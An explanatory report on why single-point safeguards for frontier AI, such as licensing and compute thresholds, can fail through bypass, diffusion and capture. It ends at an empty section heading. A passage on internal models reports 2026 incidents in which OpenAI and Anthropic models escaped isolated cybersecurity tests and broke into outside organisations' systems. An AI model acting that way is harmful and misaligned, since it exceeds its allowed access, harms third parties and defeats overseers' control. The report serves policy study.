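# Why single-point regulatory safeguards for frontier AI can fail through bypass, diffusion and regulatory capture

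## What is a single-point safeguard, and why put one at the frontier?

A single-point safeguard is a regulatory regime that depends on one control, so the whole regime fails if that control fails. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the term covers proposals to contain the dangers of the most capable systems mainly through a single licence, export rule, limit on computing power or monitored service. Critics expect such a control to fail in one of three ways. The people it should stop may get round it (bypass), the capability may spread from its first holder to others (diffusion), or the industry may influence the regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's (regulatory capture).

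Frontier models are general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A developer makes one by running a training program over enormous quantities of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, points out that the weights are essentially a single computer file. Anyone who obtains the file is in the same position as the company that trained the model, without having spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than were needed to train it. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download,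 run and modify.

### From the chip to the user

A control point is one of the six stages between chip-making and use at which someone can check or stop an AI system.

| Control point | What a regulator could check there |
|---|---|
| Chips | Who buys advanced AI chips, how many, and where the chips end up |
| Cloud computing | Which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and whether they are training AI with it |
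| Training | How much computation a developer plans to use, and what the half-trained model can already do |
| Stored weights | Whether the buildings, networks and staff rules around the file would stop a thief |
| Release | Whether tests show that the model is safe enough to offer, to whom and in what form |
| Use | Who is using the model, for what, and whether it refuses harmful requests |

Governments have already tried several of these. At the chip stage, the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined tiered export licences with caps on the computing power that each company and country could accumulate. The government has since rescinded it, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for safeguards at the next stage, where companies that rent out computing power could keep records, verify customers' activities and cut off those who break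 the rules. At the training stage, legislators have relied on compute thresholds, which trigger legal requirements when training exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023 required reports above 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reasonably objects that such rules set duties for developers but leave largely open who may later obtain the capability.

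*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why control is easiest at the top of the chain. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in a data centre that can cover several football fields, which is hard to hide. Inspectors can count the chips, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Very few companies control the supply. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds, while NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A trained model has almost none of these properties. Copying it costs almost nothing, and a single copy runs on so little hardware that an inspector would struggle to find it. Once the file leaves the developer's control, the last two control points largely disappear,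 because a person running it on private machines has no release to license and no account to monitor.

Many proposals therefore put the gate, a control point that no one may pass without permission, at the frontier developer. Sastry and colleagues count only tens of organisations at the frontier, so a small agency could know them all, and their inputs are large and visible. New dangers should also appear there first, since the most capable models are the most likely to do something no earlier model could. A regulator can learn from watching data centres that somebody is running a large job, but someone has to test the resulting model to find out what it can do, and the developer has it before anyone else.

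### The case as its advocates made it in 2023

The standard statement of this position is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They used "frontier" more narrowly than usual, to mean highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They argued that such models present regulators with three problems.

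One difficulty is what researchers have called the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, from modular arithmetic to answering questions in Farsi, have appeared abruptly, though some researchers dispute how abrupt the jumps are. Users also find ways to get more from a model after its release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers without any retraining. Tests before release can therefore miss capabilities that users discover later.

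The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to answer anyway. Often the harm depends on context the developer never sees. For example, the same copywriting skill can be used for a company's newsletter or for propaganda.

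The proliferation problem arises because leading models cost far more to train than to run. Training one in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Capabilities spread when developers publish weights, when thieves steal them, and when rivals reproduce a result. Anderljung and colleagues said rivals commonly did this within one or two years.

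Together, these problems make it risky to regulate only the hospitals, banks or power companies that use AI. Testing could miss a dangerous ability, and safeguards could fail to keep it from criminals before any regulator heard of it. The paper therefore recommended safety standards, duties to report to government and, if the risks grew severe enough, a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. It suggested licensing development because thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally long before the public does.

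Proliferation is an awkward premise for a licensing proposal. Nobody can recall a model that has spread, which is a good reason to act early, but proliferation is an equally good reason to doubt that controls on a few firms will hold for long. Anderljung and colleagues recognized this, and listed among their uncertainties whether training would keep requiring resources that only a handful of actors have.

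### An FDA for AI, step by step

In 2023 and 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, became a popular model for AI licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation endorsed licensing before the US Senate, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for one. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the idea the exact definition it had lacked. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator needs both the tests and the veto, since requiring tests alone would only impose a reporting duty, and a veto not based on tests would only be a barrier to entry.

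*Certified Safe* presents the most detailed version of the idea, modeled more on the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft certification than on the FDA. A new federal agency would take each model through five phases.

1. The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computation it intends to use. Below 10²⁶ operations, a figure that no model had reached in 2024, the process normally ends here.
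2. Above that figure, the developer applies for permission to train. It submits the model's design, a training schedule, predictions of what the model will be able to do at intermediate points, its safety measures, and evidence that its data centres can resist theft. A board of officials and independent experts verifies all this before training may start.
3. During training, the developer tests saved intermediate versions against its predictions. If the model runs far ahead of them, the board can demand tighter security or halt the run. Meanwhile the agency draws up the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
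4. The developer runs the experiments and argues its case. The agency, with full access to the model, repeats a sample of them without saying in advance which, and then approves, asks for more evidence or refuses.
5. Approval comes with a document setting out the conditions of lawful deployment. The developer must keep testing and report incidents, and the agency may inspect, suspend or revoke.

The hardest part is writing the requirements. Aviation rules can require a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI, and *Certified Safe* does not offer one. Carpenter and Ezell regard this as one of the two greatest obstacles. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have decades of statistics on it, whereas AI may cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. The other obstacle is enforcement,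 since a regulator may never hear of a model that its developer chooses not to report. Carpenter and Ezell do not call the scheme unworkable, however. American drug law began in 1906 with no power to block a new drug, and regulators gained that power only in the 1930s, after the science of testing had begun to mature.

Opponents add that delaying approval also harms people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reports that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978.

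The proposal has outlasted the debate that produced it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) restated it, adding the nuclear regulator as another template. In May 2026, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) attacked a reported White House plan for formal approval of new AI models. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the executive order that followed in June disclaims any licensing regime, but the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), considers the resulting framework voluntary in name only.

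### What a gate needs

A gate at the frontier, whatever its legal form, protects the public only under three conditions. Everyone who could cause the harm must have to pass through it, whatever the gatekeeper withholds must remain unavailable, and the gatekeeper must act in the public's interest.

Bypass means that some of the developers a safeguard is meant to cover avoid it. Under the certification scheme, a developer could understate its computing power, train a model just below the threshold or move to a country without such an agency. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a firm could lie, but argues that spending on this scale is hard to conceal. That is a reasonable answer for a 2024 training run costing a hundred million dollars, but it gets weaker as better algorithms let developers do the same work for less money.

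Through diffusion, a capability can spread even when the safeguard works as intended and nobody breaks a rule. The agency refuses a licence and the developer obeys, but some time later a company in another country has a model with the same ability. Theft of the weights produces the same outcome sooner.

Capture can occur even when every developer applies for approval and nothing leaks. The agency approves what it should refuse, or writes requirements that only the largest companies can afford to meet. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the danger arises because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them, so the regulator has to learn its job from the firms it regulates. Politicians can also corrupt the agency. The Cato Institute fears that an approval agency could punish companies out of favour with the government, which would be just as serious a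 failure, though "capture" normally refers to influence by industry.

Fixing one weakness may worsen another. An agency that lowers its threshold to cover more developers will need more people who understand these models, and many of those people work for the industry.

### One law, or one rule that binds

Counting the controls in a statute is a poor way to tell whether a regime has a single point of failure. A law might contain only a licensing requirement, but if the country also screens orders for synthetic DNA, prosecutes hackers and patches its software, those measures may still prevent harm when the licence fails. Another law may contain dozens of provisions on audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, only one of which can stop a dangerous release.

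The certification scheme has five phases, a board, inspections and repeated tests, but all of them begin with the developer's own report of how much computation it plans to use. A model that stays under the threshold, or a developer that never reports, ordinarily faces none of the later checks. In any regime, a control is a single-point safeguard if nothing else would prevent or limit the harm should it fail completely, even if the regime has many other controls.

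By this test, the 2023 advocates of frontier regulation were not proposing a single-point safeguard. Anderljung and colleagues wanted it to be one part of a wider set of policies, and specifically welcomed DNA screening. Carpenter and Ezell observe that approval usually coexists with liability law and other rules. The danger is that a legislature enacts the frontier safeguard and leaves the other policies for later.

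### The charge of brittleness

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond a few holders. Its examples include export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. The essay argues that nonproliferation cannot work for long because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling and malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement.

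They also claim that relying on it "creates brittleness in the face of shocks", by which they mean a leak of weights, a failure of the techniques that keep a model's behaviour in line, or an adversary who learns to train models. A society that had relied on preventing these events would be poorly prepared when one occurred. They think concentration makes this worse, because if a few licensed models underlie thousands of products, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and defend the likely targets of attacks.

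Narayanan and Kapoor allow for limited exceptions, and they grant that nonproliferation would be an appealing approach, "possibly even a necessary one", for anyone who expects AI to become a superintelligence, which they do not. So part of the disagreement is about how bad the worst case is, and no study of licensing will settle it. For the rest, incidents and measurements can show how often single-point safeguards fail and how soon. The claim that these safeguards are brittle also requires that they draw money and attention away from other defences. That is harder to establish, and the essay offers an argument for it but no measurements.

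## How can developers and users end up outside the rule?

Most ways around a frontier safeguard are legal. Lawmakers want to control dangerous capabilities, but nobody can reliably measure those before a model exists, so they base the rule on something officials can count, usually the computation used in training. A developer can then obey the rule and still build a model with the capabilities lawmakers wanted to control.

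*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the legal think tank LawAI, treats this as a general hazard of regulating new technology. A rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy, a stand-in term or number, that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term "misspecified" comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points because that was easier to program than a reward for winning. The agent scored highest by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, while crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

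A proxy such as a compute threshold can cover too much or too little. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour does both, since some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it, but police can enforce it far more easily than an order to drive safely. Imprecision is therefore a serious objection to a compute threshold only if the errors are large or if people who stand to gain can deliberately exploit them.

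States have escaped rules through gaps in their wording. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then turned to missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a circuit, so they did not count as being "in orbit". American early-warning systems would have missed them. The Soviets accepted a better-worded ban only in 1979.

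The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US export control on supercomputers, whose history LawAI recounts. In 1991 officials defined a supercomputer as any machine that could theoretically perform more than 195 million operations per second. Commercial computers made abroad soon passed that figure, and the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996, 12,300 million in 1999 and, after three more increases in 2000, 85,000 million. By then engineers could link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone could build such a cluster from machines below the limit, wherever officials set it. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

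### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. The six comes from the work done per parameter for each token: about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four when the training program works out how to correct it. The European Commission (2025) includes this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, for "dense" models that use all their parameters on every token. Other models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for those N is the number of active ones.

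Take a model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters, trained on 4 × 10¹³ tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and slightly less than half of California's 10²⁶. The EU therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but California does not classify it as a frontier model.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In its example, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10²³ operations. This method helps enforcement because an inspector could check the estimate against a data centre's records without seeing the model. Either estimate may be off by 30%, which makes no difference to the model above but could determine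 whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it.

### Which training counts

Pretraining is the long first run, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where a program rewards the model for good answers. California's SB 53 and the AI Act both avoid an obvious gap by counting computation used after pretraining as well. The California statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes the computation used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which the Commission takes to include nearly everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

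| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Above 10²⁵ operations, a presumption that the provider can contest | Above 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Later training by the developer | Counts, as does generating synthetic data that is not public | Counts |
| Computation left out | Training a parent model for distillation, training reward models, running tests, failed experiments | No list in the statute |
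| Who can change the number | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department, due from January 2027 |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In effect since 1 January 2026 |

Both laws are now in operation. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In Europe, the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).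 Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. President Trump revoked the US executive order with the 10²⁶ reporting rule on his first day in office.

The European exclusions can keep a capable model below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a parent model, and the Commission counts the computation used for the student but not for the parent. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large training run and still fall below the threshold. A developer that puts the parent on the market has duties for that model, but those duties do not carry over to the student.

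Companies that modify someone else's model have more room still. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than one third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, one third is 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the total that brings a new model under the presumption. The Commission sensibly set a high bar so that ordinary fine-tuning would not create thousands of regulated companies. But because the bar rises with the original model's training compute, the rule is most lenient for changes to the largest models.

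### A first filter, and the power to move it

Defenders of thresholds answer that the number is only a first filter. Under the EU's rules, a provider above the threshold can present evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Designation can cover small but dangerous models, but only if someone notices them first. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a clear cutoff to decide where to look.

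The other standard answer is to keep the threshold up to date. As of 27 July 2026, the law still set it at 10²⁵ and required the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany have wanted a higher threshold since at least 2025, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

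Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but also miss more capable ones. Cheaper chips bring more ordinary models over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. LawAI gives the example of an image classifier of fixed accuracy, which cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If the EU adopted California's threshold of 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer cover the model in the earlier example, however capable it was. No single number can correct for both trends, though regular updating is better than the drift of the supercomputer years.

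### Capability that the threshold does not register

A compute threshold works best if capability depends mainly on the size of the training run. That was a fair assumption when legislators chose these figures, because overall performance followed "scaling laws" regular enough for a regulator who knew the inputs to predict it roughly.

Caputo argues that this period may be ending. His term "pretraining frontier" means the highest capability developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone, given limited resources. The scarcest of these resources may be text. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of it, and leading models at the time seemed to use around 15 trillion. He also points to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had found their latest large runs disappointing, though he acknowledges that other researchers disputed this. The case against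 thresholds requires only that developers have other good ways to improve a model, whether or not pretraining has reached its limit.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that o1 did better on many tasks when it had more time to think, and that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model passed 10²⁶ operations.

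Neither law counts the compute a model uses to reason about a problem, because that is use and not training. Counting it would add little to the total anyway. A model needs about 2N operations to produce one token, so the example model needs about 4 × 10¹¹. Writing a million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem would take around 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of its training compute. Even if a user had it produce a thousand times as much reasoning, the total would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the training compute.

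Even when post-training is counted, a model can remain outside the rule. Industry observers quoted by Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that post-training made up 10 to 20% of a model's training compute in 2025, and expected the share to grow. At 20%, the example model's total would rise from 4.8 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations, still well below California's threshold, though the extra operations might account for most of its skill at finding software flaws. Developers can also run dozens of small models together on one task, and no statute adds up their training compute.

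Legislators could drop the compute threshold and regulate any model that tests show to be dangerous. The AI Act already allows regulators to use such tests alongside a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring it under the law. They also doubt that anyone can yet define those abilities well enough for a statute. A compute threshold has the advantage that a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply.

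Thresholds are still useful. Reasoning models start from pretrained ones, and the strongest have generally started from large ones, so a threshold of 10²⁵ still identifies most of the companies a regulator would want to know about. It is much less reliable for identifying which of their models is the most dangerous.

### Models that are never released

A safeguard that applies only at release cannot stop harm from a model that its developer uses only internally, for example to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and it excludes lending the model to someone mainly for evaluation. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission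 treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, but a pure research model meets neither condition.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 several of the company's models escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already had, so a regulator watching for unusually large training runs would have had no particular reason to single it out.

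The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Anthropic's models gained access to outside organisations' systems. One involved an internal research model. The causes differed from those in OpenAI's case. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, while the models had been told it was a simulation. Anthropic later raised the count to four, all in tests built by the same partner. The two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the access.

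These incidents are a problem for any approval scheme because they happened during the kind of testing a regulator would demand. Testers switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Stricter requirements for release would mean more such tests. A permit to train, as in *Certified Safe*, would at least let an agency set conditions for isolating a model before the tests begin.

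California's law closes part of this gap. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a summary of its assessments, by default every three months. The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the statute defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like those of 2026 could easily fall outside all of these categories.

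European officials seem to have learned of the OpenAI incident no earlier than the public did. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complaining that the EU found out from a company blog post. The Commission's powers to investigate developers took effect on 2 August, about two weeks after that post.

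### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI developers as companies. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to disclose regularly whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can spread to the rest.

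This closes several gaps, because coverage no longer depends on how much computation went into a model, whether reinforcement learning counts, or whether the public can use the result. The law would cover small models, groups of models and internal research models, as well as dangers that don't come from any single model, such as careless handling of a valuable algorithm. Companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been covered in July 2026, but keeping their tests isolated would also have required a specific rule on containment and somebody to check it.

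The most obvious way to avoid the rule is to divide the spending among several companies, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic for decades, for example through the tests of common control in banking law, and that it would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They are probably right, and SB 53 already adds the revenue of affiliated companies together. But a spending test would cover a start-up with billions from investors and few sales, while SB 53's revenue test would not. Such a start-up could train a frontier model and owe only the lighter duties: a basic transparency report, incident reports and honesty about risk.

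The entity-based approach cannot reach a dangerous model made cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, though they start from a much more sceptical position.

### Outside the jurisdiction

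Developers can't easily escape the AI Act by moving abroad, because it applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even just for download, wherever they are based. Foreign providers must generally appoint a representative in the EU. The Act is harder to enforce against developers who don't want to do business in Europe or have no assets there that the Commission could seize. The Commission can order them to withdraw a model, but this won't remove copies already on private machines.

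Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that US states with identical thresholds could still disagree about what to count, such as synthetic data or a failed run that the developer restarts, so a model could be covered in one state but not in its neighbour. Companies would have a reason to favour whichever counting method keeps them below the threshold.

Export controls are meant to deny chips to developers beyond the reach of any American licensing agency, but they also rely on imperfect proxies. After the Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 to comply and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. Commerce banned those too in October 2023, waiving the usual 30-day wait, and its secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of any further redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day." LawAI takes this as a sign that an agency can update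 its rules quickly when it wants to, but the modified chips were on sale for much of the year between the two rules.

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border, so they do not cover customers who rent computing power over the internet and never take delivery of a chip. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud companies check their customers. This would close the gap where those companies cooperate, but it would do little about data centres in countries that do not require such checks.

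Smuggling is already illegal, so better drafting does not help. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner in a scheme to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Such figures include only what investigators have found, so the full trade could be much larger. Prosecution can deter other smugglers, but it seldom recovers chips already in use abroad.

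## How quickly do others gain the same capabilities?

Refusing a licence protects the public only until someone else has a model with the same capabilities and is willing to share it. That can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because researchers publish their methods, chips and algorithms improve, and some developers publish their models' weights.

### Cheaper training

Better chips and algorithms reduce what a developer must spend to reach a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. More actors can afford that level each year (the access effect), and an actor who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead while others gain the capabilities they reached first.

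If a capability costs C₀ to train today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

If the cost of a capability fell threefold each year, one that initially cost $100 million would cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $3.7 million after three. A company still spending $100 million after three years would get 27 times as much effective training as the same sum bought at the start.

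A reasonable middle estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. The range was wide, from five months to fourteen. Newer models are consistent with this estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took less than a sixth of that and scored seven points higher on Epoch's general index of capability. That is also a fall of about 2.8 times a year. Two models are weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out cheaper chips, so the cost in dollars probably fell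 faster.

Small differences in how fast training costs fall can greatly change how long a regulator has before others catch up. If costs fall threefold a year, an organisation with $1 million could, after about four years, train a model as capable as one that costs $100 million today. This would take less than three years at the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range and nearly eight at the slow end.

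More efficient training also undermines compute thresholds. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Most people, however, never have to wait until they can afford to train a model themselves. One well-funded company can pay for the training and publish the weights, and everyone else then only has to run the model, which is also getting easier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. A capability therefore stays exclusive at most until training costs fall far enough for others to afford it, and an open-weight release usually ends the exclusivity much sooner.

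### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whether this defeats a gate depends on what the gate is meant to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the best model at a given time, whatever it can do. A fixed-capability target is a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

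A single regulatory checkpoint suits frontier models because the cost of building the best model keeps rising, so each year only a few organisations can do it and an agency can monitor them. An agency that tries to control a fixed capability has more to monitor over time, starting with two or three companies, then dozens, and eventually anyone with a good computer. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

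She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is one reason the nuclear regulator is a doubtful template for AI licensing.

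Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips a frontier cluster may contain.

Some of Toner's critics reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, since defenders with the best models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner accepts that this can partly work in some cases, but it requires defenders to use the better model in time. A water company that takes a year to install a security update gets little protection from a model it has not deployed.

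The case for licensing in 2023 combined both targets. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to discover unexpected abilities in new models, which is a frontier target, and to keep known dangerous abilities from criminals, which is a fixed target. Licensing can serve the first purpose indefinitely, but it can serve the second only until other developers catch up. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer.

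### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually estimate that interval by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. Epoch AI has done this twice with its general index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an Epoch index limited to cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The newest general figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

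| Measurement | Abilities compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | Mixed | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | Mixed | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
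| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These are all short periods for a government. Even the longest, ten months, is less time than the European Union allowed between its first duties for general-purpose models and the start of enforcement. But a defender can prepare much more in ten months than in three, so it matters why the periods differ.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of a four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. It randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. A rough calculation also supports the longer figure.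 The average gap was eight index points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap would equal almost seven months of progress.

Raschka uses another composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and compares the scores directly. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The measured lag will therefore be shorter just after a big open-weight release than just before one.

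The 17 benchmarks in the table use a different measure of lag, the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 40%, to when an open model passes it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. This method comes closest to measuring how long an ability stays exclusive, which is what a licensing agency needs to know. It can give longer lags than Raschka's method for the same release, because a new open model may pass several scores at once, including some that closed models passed long before.

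### Private tests and private models

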